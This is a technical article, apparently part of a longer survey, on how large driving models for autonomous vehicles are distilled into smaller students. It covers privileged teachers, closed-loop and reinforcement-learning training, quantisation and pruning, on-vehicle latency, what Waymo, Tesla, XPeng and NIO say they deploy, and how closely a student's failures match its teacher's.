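A language model that writes out its plan has a similar problem on a smaller scale. If it writes "12" instead of "1" in the first waypoint, it has to continue from a position the car can't have reached. Ordinary training uses correct texts, so the model gets no practice at continuing after such a mistake.

Afsharrad, Abedsoltan and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, applied on-policy training to this problem. They first trained the teacher, Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on nuScenes. Its only input is text that lists nearby objects, their predicted movements and the car's own motion. It outputs the important objects, a high-level action and six waypoints over three seconds. The student is the 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

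During training, the student writes a complete answer $\hat y$ of $n$ tokens, and the teacher gives its probabilities for each next token after the student's own words. The loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\tfrac12 D(p_i\,\|\,m_i)+\tfrac12 D(q_i\,\|\,m_i)\right)\right],\qquad m_i=\tfrac12(p_i+q_i)$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token $i$, and $D$ is the KL divergence. The loss compares both models with their average, a compromise between forward and reverse KL. It does little to protect rare options. If the student drops an option to which the teacher gives 1%, the term in brackets rises by only about 0.0035.

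The student generated half of the texts in each training batch, and the other half came from the dataset. This mix and the equal weights in the loss were the software's defaults.

As a baseline, Afsharrad and colleagues trained a second student of the same size with reinforcement learning. It also wrote its own answers, but the teacher rated only the token the student had chosen. If the student writes "3", it can't learn from this rating that "4" would have been nearly as good and "9" absurd, which the teacher's full set of probabilities would show.

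| | Teacher (8 billion) | Distilled student (1.7 billion) | Reinforcement-learning student (1.7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position error up to 1 s | 0.145 m | 0.151 m | 0.282 m |
| Up to 2 s | 0.319 m | 0.334 m | 0.540 m |
| Up to 3 s | 0.600 m | 0.634 m | 0.916 m |
| Mean of these three | 0.355 m | 0.373 m | 0.579 m |
| Mean of the errors at exactly 1, 2 and 3 s | 0.730 m | 0.772 m | 1.092 m |
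| Collision rate up to 1 s | 0.000% | 0.000% | 0.049% |
| Up to 2 s | 0.049% | 0.068% | 0.274% |
| Up to 3 s | 0.254% | 0.345% | 0.765% |
| Mean collision rate | 0.101% | 0.138% | 0.363% |
| Unreadable answers | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |

The distilled student's position error is only 5 to 6% above the teacher's, but its collision rate is more than a third higher. Collisions are rare in this test, so the collision figure is less certain. Still, safety can evidently worsen by a larger proportion than average error does.

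Averages can hide failures in individual scenes. In one scene, the car had to turn left (or right, according to the paper's main text). The teacher followed the recorded path with an average error of 1.51 m, but both students missed the turn and went largely straight on. The distilled student had a smaller error than the other student (3.09 m versus 6.29 m), yet it would also have ended up on the wrong road.

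Afsharrad and colleagues did not train a student of the same size by ordinary distillation on fixed texts. Their study therefore shows that the teacher's full probabilities work better than a rating of single tokens, but not that training on the student's own texts helped. They also used the same 5,119 frames to choose the best version of each model and to calculate the final scores.

More importantly, the whole study is open-loop. The student learns to continue from its own wrong digits, but every scene description comes from a recording in which the car is on course. If the student drifts towards the kerb in a real drive, this training has not prepared it for that situation. Afsharrad and colleagues leave closed-loop tests to future work.

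### Teachers that know where everything is

To correct the student's driving errors, the developer needs a teacher that can provide an action for any situation the student gets into, millions of times over. People are too slow for this. A simulator has the exact position of every road user, and a privileged teacher that receives these positions can respond quickly without interpreting images.

*Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) made this approach popular in driving research. The teacher received a map of the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians around the car, and learned from about four hours of driving by CARLA's autopilot. The student received only images from a forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left".

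| How the camera student learned | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| From the autopilot's recordings | 20% |
| From the privileged teacher, on the same recordings | 16% |
| The same, plus corrections on the student's own drives | 64% |
| From the teacher's answers to all four commands, on recordings only | 96% |
| All four commands, plus corrections on its own drives | 100% |

Adding a privileged teacher did not help by itself. The improvement came from using it to provide training targets that the recordings lacked, either for new situations or for other commands in the same situation. In the middle of a left turn, for example, the teacher could provide the target for a right turn. This benchmark did not count collisions as failures, so a model could score 100% and still have collisions.

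A privileged teacher drives from a map instead of camera images, so it cannot teach the student how to interpret images. In a later version of the simulator, the student completed every route in an unfamiliar town without traffic, but only 70% of them when the weather was also new. The teacher completed 100% in both cases because its map does not change with the weather.

### What the student cannot learn from a privileged teacher

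Suppose a child is standing behind one in fifty parked vans. The privileged teacher brakes at 5 m/s² for that van and drives past the other 49 at normal speed. All fifty look alike in the student's images. A student that predicts a single braking value by regression learns the teacher's average, as with the obstacle that the teacher passed on either side. It therefore brakes at 0.1 m/s² for every van, which is too weak to protect the child. More data would not change this, because the images do not show which van hides a child.

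A careful human driver slows down for every van because a child might be behind it. A teacher that can see behind the van doesn't need to, so its driving contains no examples of this caution. Correcting the student on its own drives doesn't help if the corrections come from the same teacher.

In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) instead reduced the teacher's advantage over the student. They hid road users from the rule-based teacher if the student's cameras could not see them. They also made the teacher slow down at night and in heavy rain, and treat oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turned across their path. The teacher's driving score stayed the same, but a student trained on its drives improved from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive and from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6, a benchmark with routes of about 2 km. The larger gain on the long routes fits the theory that errors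 build up, although Bench2Drive also left less room for improvement.

The teacher also received the full route, while the student received only a single target point ahead. When that point lay in the next lane, the student steered straight toward it regardless of traffic. Nguyen and colleagues gave the student three target points and changed how its network used them, which raised the scores to 89.3 and 42.1.

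Hiding the child from the teacher removes an example of braking for something the student can't see, but it doesn't teach the student to be careful near vans. To teach that caution, the developer has to build it into the teacher, as Nguyen and colleagues did for darkness and rain.

### DriveZero

In *DriveZero* (2026), a system from the carmaker Xiaomi, the privileged teacher learns to drive by reinforcement learning rather than imitation. It trains in simulated traffic built from 922,703 recorded scenes, which supply only the starting situations, the destinations and some of the other road users' movements. Training took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors.

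At each step $t$, the teacher receives the reward

$$r_t=h_t+(1-d_t)\left(g_t+\frac1H\prod_{k=1}^{6}q_{t,k}\right)$$

The penalty $h_t$ applies to serious events such as collisions, and $d_t$ is 1 if the event ends the drive and 0 otherwise. The bonus $g_t$ is for reaching the destination, and $H$ is the length of a drive, 110 steps. The six values $q_{t,k}$, between 0 and 1, rate safety, rule-following and comfort. The formula multiplies them, so if any one is zero, the driving-quality reward for that step is also zero.

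This teacher has only 5.7 million parameters, far fewer than the student's image encoder. Xiaomi has used it to drive in real traffic, with separate detection and mapping software supplying its inputs. It is useful as a teacher because of the scene information it receives, and the distillation replaces those inputs with camera images.

For each recorded frame, the teacher starts from the car's true position and drives on for four seconds. The student receives the camera images from that frame and proposes 64 trajectories, and training pulls the closest one towards the teacher's path. The student learns to choose among its proposals from a rule-based scorer like the one in Hydra-MDP, but it never drives during training.

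On NAVSIM, the teacher scored 95.8 and the student 94.8, the same as the human drivers. A comparison with a smaller image encoder shows where the benefit came from:

| Trajectories used to train the student | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Human drivers' | 93.92 |
| The teacher's, for the recorded destination | 93.61 |
| The teacher's, for several destinations | 94.41 |

For the recorded destination, the teacher's paths were slightly less useful than the human ones. But the teacher can also demonstrate turns that no driver took, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

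The student's training is open-loop, so the theory predicts trouble when the car is off course. A harder version of NAVSIM tests this by first scoring plans from recorded positions and then from displaced ones, with reconstructed camera images:

| | Recorded positions: total | Recorded positions: avoiding collisions | Displaced positions: total | Displaced positions: avoiding collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
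| Teacher | 84.1 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 94.4 |
| Student | 84.1 | 98.7 | 60.8 | 90.5 |
| Student with extra simulated scenes | 82.3 | 98.7 | 69.1 | 94.6 |

The student matches its teacher's total score from recorded positions but falls behind from displaced ones, where the gap in avoiding collisions grows from 0.4 to 3.9 points. Flaws in the reconstructed images, which affect only the student, may explain some of this increase. Adding 237,000 simulated scenes from outside the range of the recordings closed the gap. A developer can therefore train the student on a wider range of scenes without letting it drive, provided the extra scenes resemble the situations it will encounter.

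The extra scenes also raised the student's score on the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM from 39.4 to 46.6. The planner by Rao and colleagues scored 46.7 after learning from altered human trajectories without a teacher network, so a privileged teacher is not necessary to reach this level.

*TerraTransfer++* (2026) trains its first teacher without recorded driving. The simulator places vehicles on real road maps and gives each a destination 20 to 100 m ahead, and the teacher learns by driving all of them. A second teacher then learns trajectory planning from the first teacher's drives, and a vision-based student can learn from either teacher.

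### Letting the student drive during training

Da Col and colleagues let their students drive through reconstructed real scenes in AlpaSim, using rendered camera images. The software copies each situation a student reaches into a much simpler simulator without images, where a privileged teacher drives on from that point. The teacher's path becomes the student's target. Rendering is slow, so collecting the drives took about 96% of the training time.

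The score is the share of the route completed, with 80% counting as full marks. It is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the recorded path.

| | LTFv6 | VaVAM |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 26.5% | 3.9% |
| Trained on recorded human drives | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Trained on its own drives, with targets leading back to the recorded path | 32.9% | 30.7% |
| Trained on its own drives, with the teacher's corrections | 41.8% | 37.1% |

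VaVAM, a second camera-based planner, did benefit from the recorded drives, probably because it first had to adapt to rendered images. For both planners, the teacher's corrections worked best. But after this training, LTFv6 caused collisions in 23.4% of scenes, more than twice as many as before. Da Col and colleagues attribute the increase to the car getting further before something goes wrong, since the distance between collisions is about the same as before. If so, the planner mainly learned to stay on the road.

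The teacher scored 64.8% in the same test, far above both students. In a separate experiment where both teacher and student received exact positions, the student scored 93.0% and the teacher 93.3%, so much of the gap in the first test probably comes from having to work from images. The comparison is imperfect because the student given exact positions also controlled the car directly instead of through waypoints, which itself helped.

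A teacher that drives better can also produce a student that drives worse. Another teacher in this experiment scored 97.4%, but its student drove only 1.75 km between infractions, compared with 2.86 km for the student of the 93.3% teacher. The higher-scoring teacher relied on its memory of earlier moments, which it lacks when the software places it in a situation that the student created. It also drove jerkily, and its student copied that.

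In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) put the student in control of every vehicle in the scene, so one simulated moment yields many corrections. To make this fast enough, they drew the world as simple boxes and afterwards adapted only the student's perception to real images. Their planner averaged 38.5 on HUGSIM, compared with 35.7 for the same type of planner trained on human trajectories. In the most extreme scenarios, however, theirs scored 21.6 and the one trained on human trajectories scored 32.5. Their 38.5 average is also slightly below the 39.4 that DriveZero scored without extra scenes. The image encoders differ, but these results do not suggest that corrections in a simplified world work better than good open-loop copying.

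### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Once a student drives reasonably well, the developer can drop the teacher and reward good driving directly. With NVIDIA's *AlpaGym* software, the model drives through a scene in the AlpaSim simulator, receiving new images after each move. The software then scores the completed drive, for instance on progress and safety, and updates the model. According to NVIDIA's announcement on Hugging Face, a learned traffic model can make the other vehicles react to the car.

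The update method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. In its usual form, attempt $i$ with total reward $R_i$ has the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes the decisions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If three of four drives succeed with a reward of 1 and one crashes with a reward of 0, each success has an advantage of 0.58 and the crash has −1.73. If all four crash in the same way, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing, whereas a teacher could have shown it how to avoid the crash. This is a good reason to distil before this training, since the student then succeeds often enough for the rewards to differ.

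NVIDIA reports that AlpaGym improved the closed-loop driving of Alpamayo 2 Edge by 48.9% over the best version of Edge trained without closed-loop reinforcement learning. The comparison leaves out the teacher, Alpamayo 2 Super, so it doesn't show how close the student came to the teacher's performance. It also doesn't measure the benefit of distillation, since both versions of Edge may have been distilled. The percentage is relative, so a rise from 4 to 6 points would count as the same improvement as a rise from 40 to 60.

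The gain is plausible, given how much Da Col and colleagues' planners improved with closed-loop training. But NVIDIA describes building AlpaGym's rewards from AlpaSim's metrics. If the test also used AlpaSim and similar metrics, part of the 48.9% may reflect skill at that test.

Such training can also move the student away from its teacher, because the reward depends on the outcome of a drive and not on what the teacher would have done. In Da Col and colleagues' experiment with exact positions, a student trained by reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million drives to reach 95% of the teacher's score, while one trained on the teacher's corrections needed 6,800. With enough training, though, the reinforcement-learning student surpassed its teacher, driving 3.47 km between infractions against the teacher's 3.17. Its sideways movements became less like those of human drivers than the corrected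 student's did.

A developer can limit the drift. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes adding a KL term that penalises the student for departing from the teacher. For a single decision with reward $R(a)$ and a penalty of weight $\beta$ on the reverse KL, the best student probabilities are

$$q(a)\propto p(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

where $p$ is the teacher's distribution. Suppose the teacher stops at a certain amber light 90% of the time, and the reward for driving on is higher by 1 because the car makes more progress. With $\beta=2$, the student drives on in 15% of cases. With $\beta=0.5$ it does so in 45%, and with $\beta=0.2$ in 94%. A strong penalty preserves the teacher's caution, but it preserves the teacher's mistakes as well.

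## Fitting the student to the vehicle's chip

When training ends, the student is a network with 16- or 32-bit weights that runs in research software on a data-centre processor. To run it in a car, engineers round the weights, translate the network into a program for the vehicle's chip, and remove calculations it can do without. Some of these changes don't affect the trajectory, but others make the network drive slightly differently from the one the developer trained.

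### Rounding a weight

Quantisation moves each parameter, or weight, to the nearest point on an evenly spaced scale. For a group of weights whose largest absolute value is $m$, the spacing $s$ at $b$ bits and the rounded weight $\hat w$ are

$$s=\frac{m}{2^{\,b-1}-1}\qquad\qquad \hat w=s\cdot\text{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)$$

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.7:

| | 8 bits | 4 bits |
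|---|---|---|
| Spacing | 0.0055 | 0.1 |
| A weight of 0.34 becomes | 0.3417 | 0.3 |
| Error | 0.5% | 12% |
| A weight of 0.04 becomes | 0.0386 | 0 |

The chip stores only the whole number of steps for each weight (for 0.34, 62 at 8 bits or 3 at 4 bits) and one spacing for the group. A single outlier can make that spacing too coarse for the other weights. If the group also contained a weight of 7, the 4-bit spacing would be 1, and 0.34 would round to 0. Engineers therefore use small groups, each with its own spacing.

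Quantisation can change the car's trajectory by rounding the network's weights. Many of the rounding errors cancel when the network adds up thousands of products, but the remaining error may not be random. Because every decision uses the same rounded weights, they may push the car slightly to the left every time. *DA-PTQ* (2026), a study of robot arms, describes how quantisation errors distort the signal that reaches the action component and then accumulate in a closed loop.

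### Calibration

The weights are known in advance, but the intermediate values the network computes, called activations, depend on the scene. Engineers therefore run the network on a sample of driving clips (the calibration data) and use the range of activations they record to choose a spacing.

If the activations in the calibration set never exceed 6, adjacent 8-bit values are 0.047 apart. If oncoming headlights in heavy rain later produce a 9, the chip cuts it to 6. Raising the limit to 60 would prevent this but make the spacing ten times as coarse in every ordinary scene. Calibrating on ordinary clips therefore gives the best precision to ordinary driving. The car can instead calculate the range for each token, which takes some extra computation. Developers can also use quantisation-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the network adapts to it.

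Calibration doesn't always work. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *VLAQuantBench*, ran 94,574 simulated episodes with quantised robot models. When they rounded weights and activations in 126 layers of one model's action component to 4 bits without calibration, it succeeded in 7.0% of attempts. When they rounded 167 layers, it succeeded in 70.5%. Errors in different layers evidently interact, so rounding fewer layers is not always safer. Calibration on just two episodes removed the severe failures in the layers tested, but the same method made a second model worse and did not fix a third. These models controlled robot arms, and a driving model may behave differently, but the results are a good reason to test the finished version in a closed loop.

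### Translating the network for the chip

A program such as NVIDIA's TensorRT converts a trained network into instructions for a particular chip. It merges operations so that the chip reads and writes memory less often, and it chooses a number format for each operation. Merging would not change the network's output in exact arithmetic. The number format can change it a great deal, as the Foundation Model Team at the Chinese carmaker XPeng found with the company's compact driving model (*TuringPAI*, 2026).

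The team ran the model's image encoder and language model, 0.65 billion parameters in total, on one Orin-X chip. They compared the output with that of the original 32-bit network using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

| Software and number format | Time | Cosine similarity | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorRT, 32-bit | 344 ms | 0.999999 | 0.1% |
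| TensorRT, 32-bit and 8-bit | 257 ms | 0.968 | 25% |
| TensorRT, 16-bit (FP16) | 180 ms | 0.679 | not reported |
| XPeng's software, 16-bit (BF16) and 8-bit | 70 ms | 0.998 | 5.7% |

The FP16 version was the fastest that TensorRT produced, but its output was badly wrong. A likely cause is that FP16 can't represent numbers above about 65,500. BF16, another 16-bit format, covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers, with fewer digits of precision. XPeng's own software also calculates the 8-bit range for each token and keeps a few sensitive operations at 32 bits.

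A cosine similarity of 0.968 still corresponds to a difference of 25%. Even the 5.7% in the last row is hard to interpret, because the comparison stops before the part of the model that computes the trajectory. XPeng calculated its driving results with the research version of the network, so they do not show how the rounded version drives.

### Fewer image tokens

A 1,024 × 512 image cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives 2,048 tokens. TuringPAI's encoder condenses each area of 32 × 32 pixels into one token, which gives 512. About 150 learned queries then collect information from the tokens of the current frame and the three preceding frames, and only the queries go on to the language model. The language model therefore receives about 150 tokens for the four frames instead of 2,048 (4 × 512).

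Discarding tokens can change the trajectory, since the language model no longer receives everything the encoder extracted. Unlike rounding, it is also part of the network's design, so the developer has to train the student with it. It made little difference on average when XPeng compared the model with a version that kept all the tokens. Over six seconds, the average sideways error fell from 0.159 to 0.157 m with fewer tokens, and the error along the direction of travel rose from 0.986 to 0.991 m. In XPeng's simulator, the share of frames that a collision detector flagged rose from 0.258% to 0.263%. The penalty for jerky acceleration rose by 6%, while the penalty for risking a rear-end collision fell by 4%.

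### FlashDrive: drafting, reuse and fewer denoising steps

*FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5 faster without training a smaller model. It combines four kinds of shortcut with better software.

The model receives the four latest frames from each camera, three of which it already received for the previous decision. FlashDrive processes only the new frame and reuses its stored results for the other three. The network computed those results in a different context, so they are slightly out of date and change the trajectory. This raised the average error of a single trajectory from 1.72 to 2.04 m. Retraining the action component on such stored results brought the error back down to 1.73 m, but retraining the language model instead raised it to 4.69 m.

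**Drafting several tokens at once.** A small draft model proposes the next eight tokens of the reasoning trace together. The large model checks them in a single pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Checking eight tokens takes little longer than writing one, because the chip reads the weights only once. Each pass yielded 5.6 tokens on average, so a typical 16-token trace needed about three passes instead of 16. In its exact form, this method doesn't change the probabilities of the text, so it affects the trajectory only through tiny numerical differences.

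FlashDrive computes only four of the eight denoising steps that the action component uses to refine its random starting values. Across the eight steps, the corrections changed a lot at the beginning and end but hardly at all in the middle, so FlashDrive reuses an earlier correction for the other four. Reusing corrections changes the trajectory.

Quantisation reduces the language model's weights to 4 bits and its activations to 8 bits. The action component stays at 16 bits because its output is the most sensitive to numerical errors.

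The table gives times on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. The three rows after "better software" each add one shortcut to it.

| | Time per trajectory | Error of a single trajectory | Error of the best of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 717 ms | 1.705 m | 0.767 m |
| Better software | 513 ms | 1.673 m | 0.770 m |
| Plus reuse of old frames | 356 ms | 1.697 m | 0.791 m |
| Plus drafting | 401 ms | 1.633 m | 0.777 m |
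| Plus fewer denoising steps | 450 ms | 1.536 m | 0.812 m |
| All three | 176 ms | 1.563 m | 0.850 m |
| All three and quantisation | 151 ms | 1.573 m | 0.844 m |

Better software shouldn't affect the trajectory, yet the single-trajectory error changed by 3 cm. Differences of about 3 cm or less therefore mean little, including the effect of quantisation, which is at most 1 cm.

Skipping denoising steps had a larger effect. Single trajectories came closer to the recording, but the best of six was further from it, perhaps because the six had become more alike. Li and colleagues also suggest that their retraining reduces the variation between predictions. A planner that picks from six proposals would then have fewer real alternatives.

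In closed-loop tests on 100 clips, the collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15 and the rate of leaving the road from 0.41 to 0.32, while the rate of driving in the wrong lane rose from 0.45 to 0.51. With so few clips, chance could explain all three changes. The original model also did so badly in this test that subtle damage would be hard to detect.

### Pruning can damage reasoning and driving separately

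To decide what to prune from Alpamayo 1.5, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, estimated how much removing each part would harm the model's text and, separately, its trajectories. The two rankings agreed in the early layers but diverged in the later ones, so the researchers kept any part that ranked high in either.

Their version kept 94% of the original score on LingoQA, the test of questions about driving scenes, with 24% of all parameters removed. Models pruned with the best competing methods drove about as well but lost far more of their LingoQA score, which a developer who checked only the trajectories would have missed. Kim and colleagues then also removed most of the action component's inner channels, bringing the total cut to 39.4%. The model ran 1.37 times faster, and its open-loop error was almost the same as when only the language model was pruned.

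### Measured times and the hardware behind them

| Model | Hardware | Time for one trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 (10 billion parameters) | DGX Spark, desktop computer | about 4 s |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (10 billion) | Jetson Thor, robotics computer | 3.77 s |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | Jetson Thor | 0.94 s |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | RTX PRO 6000, workstation card | 0.15 s |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge (about 2.65 billion) | DRIVE AGX Thor, vehicle computer | 0.16 to 0.19 s |

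The accelerated 10-billion-parameter model takes 0.94 s on Jetson Thor, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 26 m. Edge, a smaller network, is five to six times faster on a closely related computer with the same memory bandwidth. NVIDIA also speeds it up with TensorRT and a drafting method called DFlash2, but Edge still misses the 100 ms limit given in *Alpamayo-R1*.

Jeon and colleagues break down the four seconds on the DGX Spark. Preparing the input took 0.25 s and generating the trajectory took 0.65 s. Writing a trace of 11 to 20 tokens took one to two seconds at the measured 10 tokens per second. Reserving memory in advance and replaying a recorded list of commands cut trajectory generation to 0.47 s without changing the calculation. To produce six trajectories more quickly, they also had the model write one shared trace instead of six. This can change the trajectories, though the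 effect was small. The error of the best of the six trajectories rose from 0.725 to 0.743 m, and the distance driven before the first failure rose from 132 to 137 m.

XPeng reports that TuringPAI's driving version produces 12 trajectories a second in a car, on a single Orin-X. That is one every 83 ms, but each may take longer to produce, because one part of the chip can start on the next images while another finishes the current trajectory. The 70 ms in XPeng's comparison excludes data preparation, the first stage of image processing and trajectory generation. Neither figure is directly comparable with Edge's 160 to 190 ms.

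### Why a fast time on a large GPU does not carry over

*End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimates that one model would take at least 108 ms to run on an RTX 5090, a desktop card, and at least 340 ms on AGX Thor. Thor has the higher rated computing speed for this kind of arithmetic, at 250 trillion operations a second against 210 trillion, but it reads memory at 273 GB/s, compared with 1,792 GB/s for the desktop card. Memory speed limits the model on Thor, while computing speed limits it on the desktop card.

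No fixed factor converts a model's running time on one chip to its running time on another. Before optimisation, Alpamayo 1.5 took 2.9 times as long on Jetson Thor as on an RTX 4090 gaming card. With FlashDrive's optimisations, it took 4.3 times as long, because they sped up the gaming card more. A developer who compares two students' speed on a data-centre GPU could therefore pick the one that is slower in the car.

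The estimates are also optimistic. On the RTX 5090, the rover model took 225 ms, about twice the theoretical minimum. A short laboratory test doesn't cover the conditions in a car, where the computer has to run other programs at the same time, stay within its power limit and keep working on a hot day.

### What companies say they deploy

| Company | Does the company confirm distillation? | Comparison of student and teacher |
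|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Yes | No figures in its account |
| Tesla | Yes | No figures in its announcement |
| XPeng | Yes, for visual understanding | Compares only two versions of the student |
| NIO | Describes one shared model, without a teacher | None |

Waymo says it distils its large teacher Driver into a smaller student for the car, and that it designed the onboard network to mirror the structure of its foundation model. That model has an encoder that combines camera, laser and radar data, a vision-language model for unusual scenes, and a decoder that predicts traffic and generates trajectories. The matching structure should make distillation easier, because each part of the student can copy features from its counterpart in the teacher. A separate validation layer checks the student's trajectories. Waymo says distillation retains the large models' superior performance, but it gives no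 scores, parameter counts or latencies for either model.

Tesla's FSD v14 Lite is a version of its driver-assistance software for cars with an older computer, Hardware 3. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, puts the number of these cars at roughly 4 million. It quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, as saying that the build "distills the driving behavior from AI4's v14 series". AI4, or Hardware 4, is the newer computer, so the teacher is a model that also runs in cars rather than only in a data centre. According to the release notes, as translated in *特斯拉发布v14 Lite，HW3车辆实现FSD功能升级* (互联网的那点事, 2026), distillation also passes on improvements that the newer model gained from reinforcement learning.

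Elon Musk said the older computer has only about 15% of the newer one's effective memory bandwidth, according to EVwire. If memory bandwidth limits both computers, a student on the older one that makes decisions as often as the model on the newer one can read only about a seventh as much data per decision. Elluswamy promised "significantly improved safety" but gave no figures. Notebookcheck notes that Tesla does not claim owners of older cars will get the same experience, and that v14 Lite can't drive unsupervised.

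Some of these computers then overheated. 超电实验室's *主板烧到96℃能煎蛋！特斯拉老车主破大防：别更FSD V14 Lite* (2026), which draws on Electrek's reporting, describes warnings that appear when the circuit board exceeds 90°C. Drivers lost the assistance on the road and had to park until the computer cooled, and some needed a new computer. The OECD's incident entry *Tesla FSD v14 Lite Update Causes Overheating and Hardware Failures* (2026) attributes the problem to a model too demanding for the hardware. This is plausible, but the owners' reports can't rule out other causes, such as ageing parts. Even a student that meets its time limit can be too demanding for the computer to run for hours in summer.

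Sia (2026), in *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips*, reports from a company post that TuringPAI is the student of TuringViT, XPeng's larger image encoder, which *TuringViT* (2026) describes as part of the company's driving system. XPeng's own paper, *TuringPAI*, confirms distillation, but for a narrower purpose than the announcement might suggest. The teacher is a larger vision-language model built on TuringViT, and the student copies its output probabilities while learning general image and language tasks. The driving version then learns from 298,000 hours of recorded driving. The paper describes no teacher for the trajectories, so it is evidence that XPeng distils the model's understanding of images, not its driving decisions.

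In its post, the company also claims up to 40 times faster inference on Orin. When both ran the same network, XPeng's software was 4.9 times faster than 32-bit TensorRT, so most of the claimed speedup presumably comes from comparing the student with a larger network.

NIO, another Chinese carmaker, instead uses one network for more than a dozen car models on four platforms with two kinds of chip, Ren Shaoqing, who leads its work on automated driving, told the technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026) in *对话蔚来高级副总裁任少卿*. The network accepts different cameras and still works if a car lacks a particular laser or radar sensor. Ren lists quantisation and a check of the errors between chips among the deployment steps, but not distillation. AI agents now carry out these steps in less than two hours, down from about a day.

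In Ren's example, a model with 7 billion parameters that runs 30 times a second, with five decoding steps each time, needs 500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. He seems to assume 4-bit weights, since one byte per parameter would require 1,050 GB/s.

### One teacher, several generations of cars

Cars stay on the road for ten years or more, so a carmaker soon has to support several generations of computer. NIO can use one network partly because its platforms are similar in power. The company says one of its newer chips performs about as well as the four Orin chips in its older cars. Tesla's two computers differ too much in power to share a network, because one small enough for the older computer would leave most of the newer one's capacity unused.

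A developer can train a student of a different size for each vehicle computer, but the students may then lose different skills. A larger student might still recognise a police officer's hand signals when a smaller one doesn't, even though both run under nearly the same product name. Test results for one student are therefore weak evidence about the other.

The student's cameras can also differ from the teacher's. Elluswamy says Tesla adapted v14 Lite to the older cars' cameras as well as their computer. If the teacher brakes for something that only the newer cameras resolve, the student is trained to brake for something it cannot see, as it is when a privileged teacher brakes for a child hidden behind a van.

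Some students may learn from other students. IT之家's *特斯拉重启HW3车型FSD v14 Lite推送，新增多项功能* (2026) reports that v14 is a slimmed-down version of the software for Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi, though Tesla's announcement of v14 Lite does not mention this. Errors can add up along such a chain. If each student chooses the same manoeuvre as its direct teacher in 98% of situations, the last of three models may agree with the first in only 96%. Training every student directly from the largest model would avoid the intermediate step, but in experiments by Lian and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter student reasoned worse when its teacher was larger.

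Each additional student also needs its own calibration data, conversion and tests, and the developer has to redo this work when the teacher changes. With three computers and two sets of cameras, one new teacher could require six students.

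## How closely a student matches its teacher

A student can score as well as its teacher and still drive quite differently. Suppose each passes 90 of 100 test scenes. The scores alone don't reveal whether they fail in the same ten:

| How the failures overlap | Both pass | Only one passes | Both fail | Same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| By chance only | 81 | 18 | 1 | 82% |
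| Not at all | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |

In the bottom row, the student has ten weaknesses that no test of the teacher would have revealed. In the top row, it has no new weaknesses, but comparing it with the teacher doesn't help find the ten they share. This limits one use that NVIDIA suggests for Alpamayo 2 Super in the announcement on Hugging Face, which is to evaluate the outputs of smaller models in vehicles against Super's trajectories and reasoning traces. If Super also taught the smaller model, this evaluation will tend to miss the mistakes that the smaller model learned from it.

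Two cars can pass the same test scene in different ways. For example, one may wait behind a cyclist while the other overtakes. A developer therefore needs three measurements: how well the student drives, how often it does what the teacher would do on the same input (its fidelity), and how many failures the student and teacher share.

SIMFORGE-AI's *SIMFORGE-D1.5* was made by removing parts of Alpamayo 1.5 in stages and training the remaining 7.2 billion parameters to reproduce the original's driving and reasoning. In 94 AlpaSim scenes, the teacher failed 23 times, with 8 at-fault collisions and 15 departures from the road. The student failed 24 times, with 10 collisions and 14 departures. From these totals, the number of scenes that both models failed could be anywhere from 0 to 23. A second model card, michaelvu1207's *SIMFORGE-D1.5*, reports a smaller test of 32 scenes, in which each model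 failed eight. The teacher had three collisions and five departures and the student had four of each, so at least one failure differed in scene or in kind. The two model cards give only totals, but the developers also published results for each scene, from which the overlap could be counted.

Each model drove each scene only once, which is too little for a firm comparison. The FlashDrive version of the teacher had the lowest pass rate of the three systems on the 32 scenes (62.5%) and the highest on the 94 (77.7%). The teacher might well fail in different scenes if it drove them again. A developer should therefore have the teacher drive every scene twice and measure how much the two sets of results overlap, because no student can be expected to match the teacher more closely than that.

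### Measuring agreement

When the models choose among manoeuvres, the simplest measure of fidelity is top-1 agreement, the share of inputs on which student and teacher give the highest probability to the same manoeuvre. The average KL divergence also accounts for the less likely manoeuvres.

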